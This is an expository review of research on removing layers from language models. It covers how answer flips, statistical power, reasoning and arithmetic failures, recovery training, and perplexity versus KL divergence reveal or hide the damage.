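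In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or from wrong to right, a flip, and found flips across many kinds of compression. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the count on MMLU by 43 per cent. Most of their experiments used quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, but they also followed Gromov and colleagues in removing increasing numbers of the last layers of Llama2-13b. MMLU accuracy barely changed, while the number of flips grew almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

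Gains and losses nearly balance even though, on a four-option question, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. In Llama2-13b-chat, the average margin on MMLU was 0.720 when the answer was right and 0.435 when it was wrong, so a disturbance of a given size changes wrong answers more often. Under one 4-bit quantization scheme, this model changed 8.7 per cent of its right answers and 16.9 per cent of its wrong ones.

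These rates alone would not keep the score the same. If the model originally answered half of the questions correctly, it would go from right to wrong on about 4.4 per cent of all questions and change its wrong answer on about 8.5 per cent. For the score to hold, about half of those changed answers would have to become right, but choosing at random among the remaining options would make only a third right. Dutta and colleagues note that the share is typically above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. This would happen, for example, if the correct answer was often the model's second choice.

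Many answers can flip without the model losing any ability. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that Vicuna-7B scored 52 per cent on the two-option test WinoGrande both before and after 6-bit quantization, although it was right both times on only 29.4 per cent of the questions. They interpret this as a hidden change in behaviour. But the intact model was mostly guessing, since 52 per cent is close to chance on a two-option test, and quantization changed its guesses. Two unrelated guessers with that accuracy would both be right on about 27 per cent of the questions.

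*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examines 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, including copies with layers removed. A flip here means that the altered copy's most probable next token differs from the original model's. The flip rate closely followed the total variation between the old and new predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The median ratio of the two was 1.05.

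Total variation also detects changes that don't flip the answer. It is 0.40 between the first two columns of the table above. Felicio proves that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the old margin, which is 0.275 here. The change was therefore large enough to flip the answer, and would have done so if all the probability that A lost had gone to B. Instead, that probability was split among three other options, and A stayed narrowly ahead.

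Neither measure shows how much a changed decision harms performance. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K text, but one had lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8. Flips measure how faithfully a shortened model reproduces the original, and Dutta and colleagues treat them only as a warning. A high flip rate at constant accuracy after a layer is removed is good evidence that the removal changed the model's decisions, but finding out whether the model got worse still requires a test of what it can do.

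### How small a drop can a test detect?

Papers on pruning often report that a score shows no significant drop. How much this means depends on the number of questions. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a score p on n questions has the standard error

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

which is the typical size of the chance error in the score. Likelihood scoring itself involves no chance, since the same model gives the same answers every time. The error arises because another set of similar questions would have given a different score.

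MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is 0.42 percentage points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.8 points either way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example of a 164-question test with a standard error of 4 points. AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test language models, has only 30 problems a year. At 50 per cent accuracy, its standard error is 9.1 points, and the interval extends about 18 points either way. The test would probably not detect it if a pruned model lost a tenth of its ability on such problems.

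Asking each AIME problem many times reduces the noise from the model's random choice of tokens, but not the noise from the choice of problems. With 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, a naive calculation that treats all 960 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points. This is too low because there are only 30 different problems. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, cites work in which the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one.

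A comparison between an intact and a shortened model can be more precise, because both answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference question by question. If a share b of the answers turns wrong and a share c turns right, the standard error of the change in score is

SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

In the earlier example, with b = 0.10 and c = 0.09, the score falls by 1.0 point. On 14,000 questions, the paired standard error of that change is 0.37 points, so the drop is significant at the 5 per cent level. Treating the two scores, 70 and 69 per cent, as coming from separate sets of questions raises the standard error to 0.55 points, and the same drop is no longer significant. On 1,000 questions, even the paired standard error is 1.4 points, so the test would usually miss a drop of this size.

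A drop may therefore fail to reach significance only because the test was too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that compression is nearly lossless, and proposes a stricter standard. The researcher names a margin in advance, say 2 points, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of 2 points or more and the other to rule out a gain that large. Both tests must succeed to show that the scores are equal within the margin. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in score to lie entirely inside the margin.

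A model can pass one standard and fail the other. In the example with 14,000 questions, the 90 per cent interval for the loss is 0.4 to 1.6 points, so the shortened model is significantly worse than the original but also equal to it within 2 points. Suppose instead that a model solves 15 of 30 AIME problems both before and after losing a layer, with three answers turning wrong and three turning right. The score does not drop, but the interval extends 13 points in each direction, so the test cannot establish equality within 10 points.

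Showing that two scores are equal within a narrow margin requires a very large test. Suppose that 19 per cent of the marks change, with gains and losses exactly balanced in the long run. A researcher would need about 16,000 questions, more than MMLU contains, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the scores are equal to within 1 point. Even then, the result would apply only to the marks. The first two columns of the table above would get the same score on a test of any size.

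## Which abilities fail after a few layers are removed, and does retraining restore them?

*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many layers a reasoning model can lose, using the 2024 AIME competition and two other hard tests. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing earns almost nothing, compared with about a quarter of the marks on a four-option test. An AIME solution can also take thousands of tokens.

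### Long chains of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and it usually does better with more tokens to work in. Wang and colleagues studied this effect, known as test-time scaling, in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and s1.1-7B, a 28-layer version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further on 1,000 worked solutions. They gave each model between 512 and 8,192 tokens for its working and averaged the scores over three runs. Another language model marked the answers, so that an unusual format would not count as an error.

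The researchers shortened the models with three methods: ShortGPT; reverse-order pruning, which works back from the second-to-last layer; and LaCo, which merges similar layers. In Qwen3-8B, ShortGPT removed layers 20 and 17 first, and reverse-order pruning removed layers 34 and 33 first.

As ShortGPT removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, the MMLU score fell slowly, but the AIME score was close to zero by the time a tenth of the layers were gone. The detailed results suggest that most of the collapse came with the removal of the second layer, although the paper's introduction places it at the first. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B still improved with more tokens, and it roughly matched the intact model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Averaged over the three pruning methods, it solved 43 to 48 per cent of the AIME problems at 8,192 tokens with one layer missing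 and 14 to 18 per cent with two, depending on the set of runs. The smaller model was more fragile. Losing one layer substantially reduced its gains from extra tokens, and after losing two it gained nothing from them and sometimes did worse.

MMLU and AIME differ in difficulty, marking and the rewards of guessing as well as in length, so the contrast between them does not isolate long reasoning. Length alone could still explain part of it. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time will complete 61 per cent of such solutions, but at 98 per cent per step it will complete only 13 per cent. A test with one-step questions could easily miss that decline. (The calculation is too pessimistic for a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes.)

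Occasional slips cannot be the whole explanation, though, because there must be problems that the shortened model almost never solves. Wang and colleagues also drew up to 32 answers per AIME problem from Qwen3-8B and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If the model with two missing layers had a 15 per cent chance on every problem, 32 attempts would solve 1 − 0.85^32, or 99 per cent, of them. But it still scored substantially below the intact model however many answers they drew.

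In a further experiment, they removed each layer of both models, one at a time, and repeated the AIME test. Nearly all the layers mattered, and removing a single one often lowered the score substantially. A test with 30 problems is too small to rank the layers or to confirm a slight loss, but large drops throughout the stack are hard to reconcile with the idea that many of these layers do nothing.

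### Repetition

The shortened models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an output as looping if it contained the same string of 30 tokens at least ten times. By this definition, 30 per cent of outputs from the intact s1.1-7B looped, compared with 77 to 97 per cent after one layer was removed. On one AIME problem, the shortened model correctly found that the prime it needed was 17, then repeatedly wrote that 17 divides 83521 − 17.

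Stopping the loops did not restore the scores. After the shortened models were retrained on worked solutions, at most 3 per cent of outputs looped, but accuracy stayed well below the original. On the same AIME problem, the retrained model no longer looped, but it settled on the prime 11 and answered 5 instead of the correct 110. Retraining also restored some outward signs of careful work. The intact s1.1-7B checked its results 2.2 times per problem on average, compared with 0.9 times after ShortGPT removed one layer and 2.3 times after retraining.

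With one layer missing, penalising repeated tokens during generation lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME score further, from 47.8 to 12.2 per cent under the strongest penalty. This result is hard to interpret because the published tables do not report results for the intact model under the same penalty, and any mathematical solution has to repeat numbers and symbols.

Shrestha and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, where they removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Qwen and Llama still wrote largely normal text near the sharpest drops in mathematics and programming scores. Mistral without layer 24 produced rambling text after a valid answer, but its score did not drop. A model can therefore fail without repeating itself, although repetition is a common symptom of layer removal.

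### Arithmetic and brackets

Gromov and colleagues had already found that GSM8K scores fall as soon as pruning begins. Shrestha and colleagues examined the errors in the answers. One GSM8K problem describes a man with 4 chickens who later has 8 times as many, each laying 6 eggs a day, and asks how many eggs they lay in a week. A pruned model correctly calculated that there were 32 chickens and set up the right multiplications, but got both products wrong, writing 32 × 6 = 364 and 364 × 7 = 2448.

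To test arithmetic separately from writing, the researchers gave the models 200 arithmetic problems with one-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and recorded each model's top-ranked token. They also had Qwen2.5-7B write out its answers to the same problems and supply the missing final bracket in 200 short pieces of Python code. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, with all 28 layers, after losing 7 of them, and after recovery training.

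| Test | Intact | Pruned | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, first token only | 96 | 37 | 74 |
| Sums, written answer | 80 | 22 | 59 |
| Missing bracket | 85 | 40 | 49.5 |

Errors cannot build up over a one-token answer, so the drop from 96 to 37 per cent means that pruning damaged the calculation itself. But these sums require the model to do two operations in one pass, without writing out any steps. The intact Llama-3.1-8B gets only about 60 per cent of them right, though it solves 79.3 per cent of GSM8K problems, where it can write out one step at a time.

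Damaged arithmetic explains only part of the loss on GSM8K. Shrestha and colleagues sampled 100 wrong answers from the intact Qwen model and 100 from the pruned and retrained one, and had a language model classify the errors. Purely arithmetical errors rose from 14 to 23, while logic errors barely changed, from 67 to 66. The researchers conclude that calculation causes a larger share of the failures after pruning. But the pruned model also made far more errors in total, since it answered only 29.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 89.4 per cent for the intact model. If these shares hold across all wrong answers, logic errors rose from about 7 to 47 in every 100 questions, and purely arithmetical ones from about 1.5 to 16. On these figures, about two-thirds of the additional failures were logic errors and about a quarter were purely arithmetical.

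Code generation failed in a similar way. HumanEval+ tests models by running the short Python functions they complete. Without layer 23, Qwen made many more bracket errors, and one pruned model closed a square bracket with a round one. The controlled bracket test in the table confirms the problem. The pruned model got 40 per cent right, which is not far above the roughly one third it would get by guessing among the three kinds of closing bracket.

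Which ability fails first seems to depend on the model and on the layers removed, so no single generation test can replace the others. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that summarising survived the loss of a single layer better because it depends less on specialised skills like arithmetic, but their other results make this doubtful as a general rule. After losing two layers from the end of the stack and being retrained, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87 per cent of its GSM8K score but only 4 per cent of its XSum score. Llama2-7B had also lost almost all its ability to summarise after ShortGPT's layer removal.

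### How much retraining restores

Shrestha and colleagues did most of their recovery training on the intact model's answers to a large set of general prompts. Like Gromov and colleagues, they trained only small matrices added to the pruned model. After losing 8 of its 32 layers and being retrained, Llama-3.1-8B recovered to 90 per cent of its original performance on seven multiple-choice tests, but its average on four generation tests reached only 63 per cent of the original. With two layers removed, its average on the generation tests was 86 per cent of the original.

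They then tried a set-up that should favour recovery, training all the weights of three pruned models on GSM8K's own training problems, with eight answers per problem from the intact model, and testing on GSM8K. Before this training, Llama solved 0.9 per cent of the test problems and Qwen 2.1 per cent. The table compares the highest scores during the run with the best scores from general prompts in the main experiments, where the models had also lost about a quarter of their layers.

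| Model | Intact | Trained on GSM8K problems | Trained on general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 51.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 65.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 11.3 | 19.4 |

No model returned to its original score. For two of the three, the training expected to work better did worse than the general kind. Only 42.6 per cent of the self-generated answers in Mistral's training set were correct, which may partly explain its result. Llama's were 86 per cent correct, so wrong answers are a less likely explanation there. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, later raised Mistral's score to 28.5 per cent, but further training lowered it.

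Retraining the same way on ten times as much data had mixed results. Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 33 to 54 per cent of the original, but its score on MBPP+, a second programming test, fell from 40 to 26 per cent of the original. The average over the four generation tests hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues also failed to restore test-time scaling. They trained on either 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions, and the larger set helped more, especially when two or three layers were missing. Even with the larger set, the gap to the intact model widened as the models had more tokens to work in. The summary leaves out one exception. For the method with added matrices, they tried five learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights. At one of these rates, Qwen3-8B without layers 34 and 33 solved 57 per cent of the AIME problems and 93.4 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition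 problems. Without layers 20 and 17, it solved at most 20 per cent of the AIME problems at any rate. The 57 per cent overstates the recovery, because it is the best of five results on 30 problems and the other four ranged from 20 to 47 per cent. Still, the results suggest that some pairs of layers are much easier to replace than others.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report more favourable results in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*. They removed the last 8 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained only the output matrix and the last three remaining layers, which took about two hours on two graphics processors. The average score over eight multiple-choice tests was 63.0 per cent for the intact model and 58.1 per cent for the retrained one, or 59.8 per cent with a different set of training examples. Similar training raised the intact model's average by only 0.4 points, so the recovery was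 not just a benefit that any model would get from the extra examples. In the ICLR version, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that their method also outperforms other pruning methods on Llama-3-70B.

These results are compatible with the failures above, because Lu and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests and perplexity. Shrestha and colleagues give figures for the same model after its last 8 layers were removed and it was retrained with added matrices. It kept 82 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests (a figure they took from Lu and colleagues), but only 45 per cent on GSM8K and 11 per cent on HumanEval+.

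The training material can matter as much as the amount. When Lu and colleagues retrained their pruned model on MMLU's training questions, it scored 58.9 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.7 per cent after retraining on general instructions. In *From LLMs to LRMs*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used ShortGPT to prune a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B by 20 per cent, then retrained it separately on five datasets. It solved 80.7 per cent of GSM8K problems after training on the reasoning examples used to produce the original model, and 32 to 48 per cent after training on the other four datasets. A researcher who tried only those four would have greatly underestimated how far the model could recover.

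Nvidia's Minitron is the largest retraining effort in this group. Nvidia removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the intact model's predictions. Shrestha and colleagues trained the public version further on answers to general prompts. It then solved 23.9 per cent of GSM8K problems and was still poor at the one-digit sums. They describe the GSM8K score as 49.2 per cent of the original performance, which implies an original score of about 48.6 per cent. However, it is only 30 per cent of the 79.3 per cent they report for the instruction-tuned Llama.

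Minitron is weak evidence about removing a few layers, because its developers removed 16 of its 32 layers. They also report better results after further training stages that the public version did not go through, including some on mathematics and code. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the case as suggestive.

### What a recovered score shows

Recovery training changes the weights of the remaining layers, so the restored score comes from a different model. It shows that the deleted layers were replaceable, but not that they were inactive. Deleting inactive layers would not have lowered the score. Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 79.3 to 0.9 per cent when eight layers were deleted, so at least one of them was active, however much of the score later training restored.

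During the training, the remaining layers may have adjusted to their changed inputs, so that computations they could already do started to work again, or they may have learned a new version of what the deleted layers had computed. We can't tell which happened from the score. Adjustment is the more plausible explanation after a short run on little data, and Gromov and colleagues interpret their recovery results this way. Longer training leaves more room for new learning. With enough training, recovery is little different from training a new, shallower model, and we could learn almost nothing about the deleted layers from a high score.

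One successful retraining run is enough to prove that a set of layers is replaceable, but a failed run shows only that one combination of data, method and budget was not enough. The score it reached is a lower bound on what training can achieve. Mistral's GSM8K score was 11.3, 19.4 or 28.5 per cent depending on how it was retrained, and a researcher who had stopped at the first result would not have known that the higher scores were possible. Shrestha and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown recovery to be impossible, and Wang and colleagues leave open that retraining on a much larger scale could succeed.

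### Removing layers or making them narrower

Some of a pruned model's losses might come from having fewer weights, rather than from losing whole layers. Ding and colleagues compared removing whole layers (depth pruning) with keeping every layer but making it narrower (width pruning). They pruned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason at length, and retrained each pruned model on the data its original had been trained on. They tested the models on 17 tasks: seven classification tasks, five generation tasks without written reasoning, and five reasoning tasks. The table shows the average performance loss as a percentage of the intact model's score.

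| Tasks | 20% pruned, depth | 20% pruned, width | 40% pruned, depth | 40% pruned, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10.2 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 30.6 |
| Generation | 22.9 | 22.3 | 55.6 | 41.8 |
| Reasoning | 43.6 | 50.2 | 85.4 | 77.7 |

If the deleted layers had been inactive, depth pruning should have lowered performance very little, and certainly much less than width pruning, which removes a similar number of weights from layers throughout the model. At 20 per cent, depth pruning lowered performance only slightly less than width pruning on classification and reasoning, and no less on generation. The comparison is imperfect because width pruning also tries to pick the least useful weights.

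Ding and colleagues conclude that width pruning is more robust for generation and reasoning, and that depth matters more than width when pruning is heavy. The reasoning results support this only at 40 per cent pruning, and the advantage there comes from one of the two width methods, SliceGPT, which shrinks the model's internal vectors. SliceGPT lost 68 per cent of the reasoning performance. The other width method lost 87 per cent, a larger loss than one of the four depth methods had. Most of SliceGPT's lead came from MATH500, where it solved 29 per cent of the problems and no depth method solved more than 4.4 per cent. At 60 per cent pruning, both approaches lost about 94 per cent on the reasoning tests.

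### Mismatch or lost function?

Someone who believes the deleted layers did nothing could argue that these failures come from a mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut, rather than from losing any computation the deleted layers performed.

There is good evidence that mismatch causes some of the damage. *Prune&Comp* describes a training-free repair that multiplies the state at the cut by a constant to make up for the growth the missing layer would have caused. In the most striking example, LLaMA-3-8B lost 5 layers, and its average perplexity on three collections of text was 512.78 without the method and 16.34 with it, compared with 8.54 for the intact model. But the method also chooses layers one at a time, so it may remove different layers from those removed without it, and the whole improvement cannot be attributed to rescaling. A separate experiment tested rescaling alone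 on the same model with 7 layers missing. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 57.76 to 35.38, compared with 6.14 for the intact model. Measured by average loss per token, rescaling undid about 22 per cent of the damage.

The other 78 per cent may not be lost function, because a single constant can correct only the size of the state, and the mismatch may also affect its direction. After recovery training on general prompts, Llama's GSM8K score rose from almost nothing to 60.1 per cent. That rise is also easier to explain if much of the ability had survived in the remaining layers and the cut had made it unusable.

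Qwen and Llama could lose a layer and still write fluently while failing at sums. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, in which an unfamiliar input garbles everything. A subtler version is still possible, because later layers may need a precise input for arithmetic but only a rough one for fluent text. This could be tested by correcting the state at the cut and then repeating the arithmetic and bracket tasks. *Prune&Comp* covers only perplexity, MMLU and question answering, and Shrestha and colleagues retrained their models without first trying such a correction.

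Even if mismatch explained every failure, that would not show that the deleted layers did nothing. A mismatch does harm only because later layers respond to what the deleted layers used to add.

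## What does perplexity reveal about removed layers, and what does it hide?

Unlike a multiple-choice mark, perplexity changes with every shift in the probability of the token that comes next. It should therefore register damage that a benchmark misses. The loss curves published by Gromov and colleagues show that it does, up to a point. (Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order.)

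Gromov and colleagues measured the loss on passages of C4 web text held out from the recovery training. To compare models with different vocabularies, they divided this loss by the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all its tokens. The uniform model's loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens.

Without recovery training, the loss jumped fairly abruptly to the level of random guessing, at roughly the fraction of removed layers where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With recovery training, the loss of all seven models returned to near its original level and rose slowly, in nearly a straight line, as more layers were removed. This slow rise continued through the point where MMLU accuracy fell to chance, which happened despite the recovery training. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy collapsed with 40 to 50 per cent of the layers removed, but the loss grew slowly up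 to at least 80 per cent.

Before the collapse, the loss is the more sensitive measure because it rises while accuracy stays flat. After the collapse, someone who looked only at the loss would miss a complete failure on MMLU.

### Why one curve is smooth and the other has a cliff

Gromov and colleagues connect this mismatch with an argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). That paper is about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. It proposes that the suddenness often comes from the way researchers score the answers. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the model gives the correct token a probability of exp(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is about

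exp(−ℓ)^n = exp(−nℓ)

If the tokens are treated as independent, a rise in loss from 0.05 to 0.22 nats per token lowers the chance of a correct five-token answer from 78 to 33 per cent. Multiple-choice marking distorts results differently, by turning a gradual change in probability into a step from right to wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities that other researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under multiple-choice marking or exact matching. They used the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, to rescore multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown sudden jumps, and the jumps disappeared.

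The same reasoning applies to layer removal, but it does not fully explain the MMLU cliff. Scoring each question as right or wrong produces a cliff in average accuracy only if many answers flip at about the same point. If the model's margins varied widely across questions, accuracy would decline gradually. Other MMLU results also count against this explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training and scored them on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the training loss had dropped below a certain level, so the threshold remained even with continuous measures.

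Before recovery training, the loss also jumped suddenly as layers were removed. It was calculated with the same formula then, so the formula is unlikely to explain the smooth curve after recovery training. A more likely reason is that recovery training optimises next-token prediction on C4, which is exactly what the curve measures. It could restore the prediction of ordinary web text without restoring whatever the model needs to choose between four answer letters. Gromov and colleagues list the question as open. Plotting the probability of the correct letter against the number of removed layers would help to answer it, because a sudden drop in that probability could not come from marking each answer as simply right or wrong.

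### What an average can hide

Suppose an intact model has an average loss of 2.00 nats per token. Removing one layer adds 3 nats to the loss on 1 per cent of tokens and doesn't change the loss on the rest. The average rises by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 nats, and perplexity rises from e^2.00 = 7.39 to e^2.03 = 7.61. Removing a different layer adds 0.03 nats to the loss on every token, which produces the same average and the same perplexity.

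The two shortened models can both have a perplexity of 7.61 yet behave very differently. An extra 0.03 nats of loss multiplies a token's probability by 0.97, so 0.60 becomes 0.58, which hardly anyone would notice. An extra 3 nats multiplies it by 0.05, so 0.60 becomes 0.03. This happens to ten tokens in a text of 1,000, and if those ten include the name or number that a question asks for, the answer is lost.

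Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, reported a gap of this kind before the best-known experiments on layer removal. They set individual weights to zero in Vicuna chat models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, so their results concern pruning in general rather than layer removal. With the better pruning methods, perplexity did not change markedly until 45 to 60 per cent of the weights were gone. The team then assembled existing tests into LLM-KICK (Knowledge-Intensive Compressed LLM Benchmark) and measured how much pruning it took for a model to lose more than 5 per cent of its original performance. On trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, every method caused a loss that large by the time 30 to 35 per cent of the weights were gone, and the wrong answers were often fluent.

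The decline on MMLU was gentler because, according to Jaiswal and colleagues, choosing an answer is easier than producing one. Models with half their weights removed could still summarise, and they still answered well when the prompt included a document with the relevant facts. We would expect this pattern if the damage fell on a small share of tokens, but the study did not break the loss down by token, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

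### Different yardsticks select different layers

Many pruning methods use perplexity both to choose which layers to remove and to judge the result. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (April 2026) tested how much the choice of layers depends on the metric. The study removed seven or nine layers from LLaMA3 8B, LLaMA3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, without recovery training, and chose the layers in two ways. One minimised perplexity on C4. The other used a "task likelihood margin", which favours models that assign a higher likelihood to right answers than to wrong ones, on a collection of commonsense questions. Each calibration set had 64 examples.

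They ran seven search methods for each metric. The simplest, one-shot selection, measures the harm from removing each layer alone, then deletes the layers whose removal did the least harm. Greedy selection repeats the measurement after every deletion, and beam search does the same while keeping the five best candidates. The other four were a genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, constrained binary optimisation and a fast block-selection method.

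Selecting layers by perplexity mostly removed neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the stack, while selecting by margin removed more scattered layers. The table shows some results for one-shot selection. Perplexity is averaged over three text collections, and accuracy (in per cent) over six likelihood-scored tests.

| Model | Layers removed | Yardstick for choosing them | Perplexity | Accuracy |
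|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 0 | | 10.27 | 75.89 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 7 | C4 perplexity | 21.02 | 59.27 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 7 | Answer margin | 166.25 | 62.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | | 15.64 | 74.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | C4 perplexity | 32.42 | 54.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | Answer margin | 54,071 | 53.30 |

The last row shows most clearly why perplexity is worth measuring. Guessing uniformly among all of Qwen3's tokens would give a perplexity of about 152,000, so the model in this row has lost most of its ability to predict text. Yet its accuracy is within 1.5 points of the model above it, and well above the 37.5 per cent expected from guessing on these tests.

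The researchers also ranked the seven searches by perplexity and by accuracy and correlated the two rankings, with a positive correlation meaning that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. When layers were chosen by margin, the correlation was positive for all six combinations of model and number of layers removed, with a median of 0.55. When layers were chosen by perplexity, it was negative for five of the six, with a median of −0.27. In Qwen3 8B without seven layers, for example, constrained binary optimisation gave the highest perplexity of the seven searches, 53.42, and the highest accuracy, 62.43 per cent.

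These correlations are weak evidence that low perplexity is a bad sign. With only seven searches, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of the twelve does. Choosing layers by perplexity also leaves little variation in perplexity to correlate with anything. When seven layers were removed from LLaMA3.1 8B, all seven searches ended with perplexities between 19.59 and 21.02, and three gave identical results. Choosing by margin produced perplexities that differed by factors of up to several hundred, and the models with the highest perplexities were also inaccurate. These results suggest that perplexity can identify a badly damaged model but does not reliably rank models in similar condition.

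*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* mainly argues that a layer is redundant only relative to a model, an objective and a set of data, because the layers chosen for removal changed with the measure used. Removing an inactive layer would do no harm by any measure, so a layer whose removal does little harm by one measure and a lot by another must be active. The different choices don't rule out a few inactive layers, because a search that has to remove seven layers will remove seven even if only one or two are harmless to remove.

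The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title, which says calibration matters more than search. Changing the calibration measure shifted average accuracy by at most 5.76 points, while changing the search method shifted it by up to 7.51. The researchers acknowledge this and claim a dominant effect only for perplexity and the pattern of removed layers. Even for perplexity, search can matter more than they found. When Su and colleagues removed four pairs of layers from Gemma-3-4B without repair, one-shot selection gave nearly seven times the perplexity of the best possible choice.

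The study also cannot separate the effects of objective and text, because its two measures differ in both. Su and colleagues changed only the text, selecting layers by next-token loss on conversations instead of Wikipedia text. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, this changed average accuracy on five commonsense tests by at most 1.2 points. When they instead selected layers by the likelihood of the right answers to training questions from those tests, accuracy was 2.9 to 9.3 points higher than with the loss on Wikipedia text. That switch changed both the objective and the text, but the small effect of changing the text alone suggests that the objective matters more.

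Their results on MMLU show how far the two measures can diverge. They removed 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and filled the gaps with fitted linear maps. Searching for the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text led them to remove middle layers, while using ShortGPT's similarity score led them to remove deep ones.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 13.7 | 68.4 |
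| Layers chosen for low perplexity | 22.6 | 27.0 |
| Layers chosen by ShortGPT | 39.4 | 67.1 |

The middle layers looked more dispensable than the deep ones by perplexity, but less dispensable by MMLU. Removing middle layers gave the better perplexity but left the model close to guessing on MMLU, while removing deep layers barely lowered its MMLU score. Qwen3-14B showed the same reversal, scoring 24.7 per cent on MMLU with middle layers removed and 68.4 per cent with deep layers removed. In both models, the versions with middle layers removed had lost the ability to pick the right answer, though they still answered in the right format. They gave the four answer letters at least 80 per cent of the probability and did not simply repeat one letter.

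Such reversals are not typical. In 10 of the 14 cases where Su and colleagues could evaluate every possible choice of layer pairs, the choice with the lowest perplexity was also the most accurate on the commonsense tests, or within one standard error of the most accurate.

### Comparing whole predictions

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose an intact model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a shortened model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token comes next, the loss is the same for both, although the prediction has changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the complete predictions. With p for the intact model's probabilities and q for the shortened model's,

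KL = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the example it is 0.04 nats. It is zero only if the two predictions are identical and can never be negative.

Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting another measure alongside perplexity because gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others in an average loss. They compared the log-probabilities of individual tokens in Wikipedia text before and after four kinds of quantization. The differences looked like symmetric noise, which would leave perplexity unchanged however large the noise was.

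Complete cancellation is less likely than this suggests. If the intact model had generated the text, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence, so any change to the predictions would raise the loss on average. Gains can fully offset losses only where the intact model's probabilities were wrong. Real models are imperfect enough for some cancellation. Dutta and colleagues present the noise as an analogy.

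KL divergence still has the averaging problem, because researchers usually report its mean over all tokens. A mean of 0.03 nats can come from a small change on every token or a large change on a few. In the altered models that Felicio studied, a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence on math solutions, where most tokens are nearly certain. The divergence was more evenly spread on natural text. As a result, the number of top-ranked tokens that changed at the same mean KL differed between the two kinds of text.

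Felicio then compared pairs of altered models whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 per cent. Within one original model and one text, KL was almost always higher for the altered model with more changed tokens. Across different models and texts, KL put 10.8 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3 per cent for total variation. At a given KL, layer removal also changed about 6 per cent fewer top-ranked tokens than the trend across all methods predicts, so KL slightly overstates the effect of layer removal on the top-ranked token compared with other kinds of compression.

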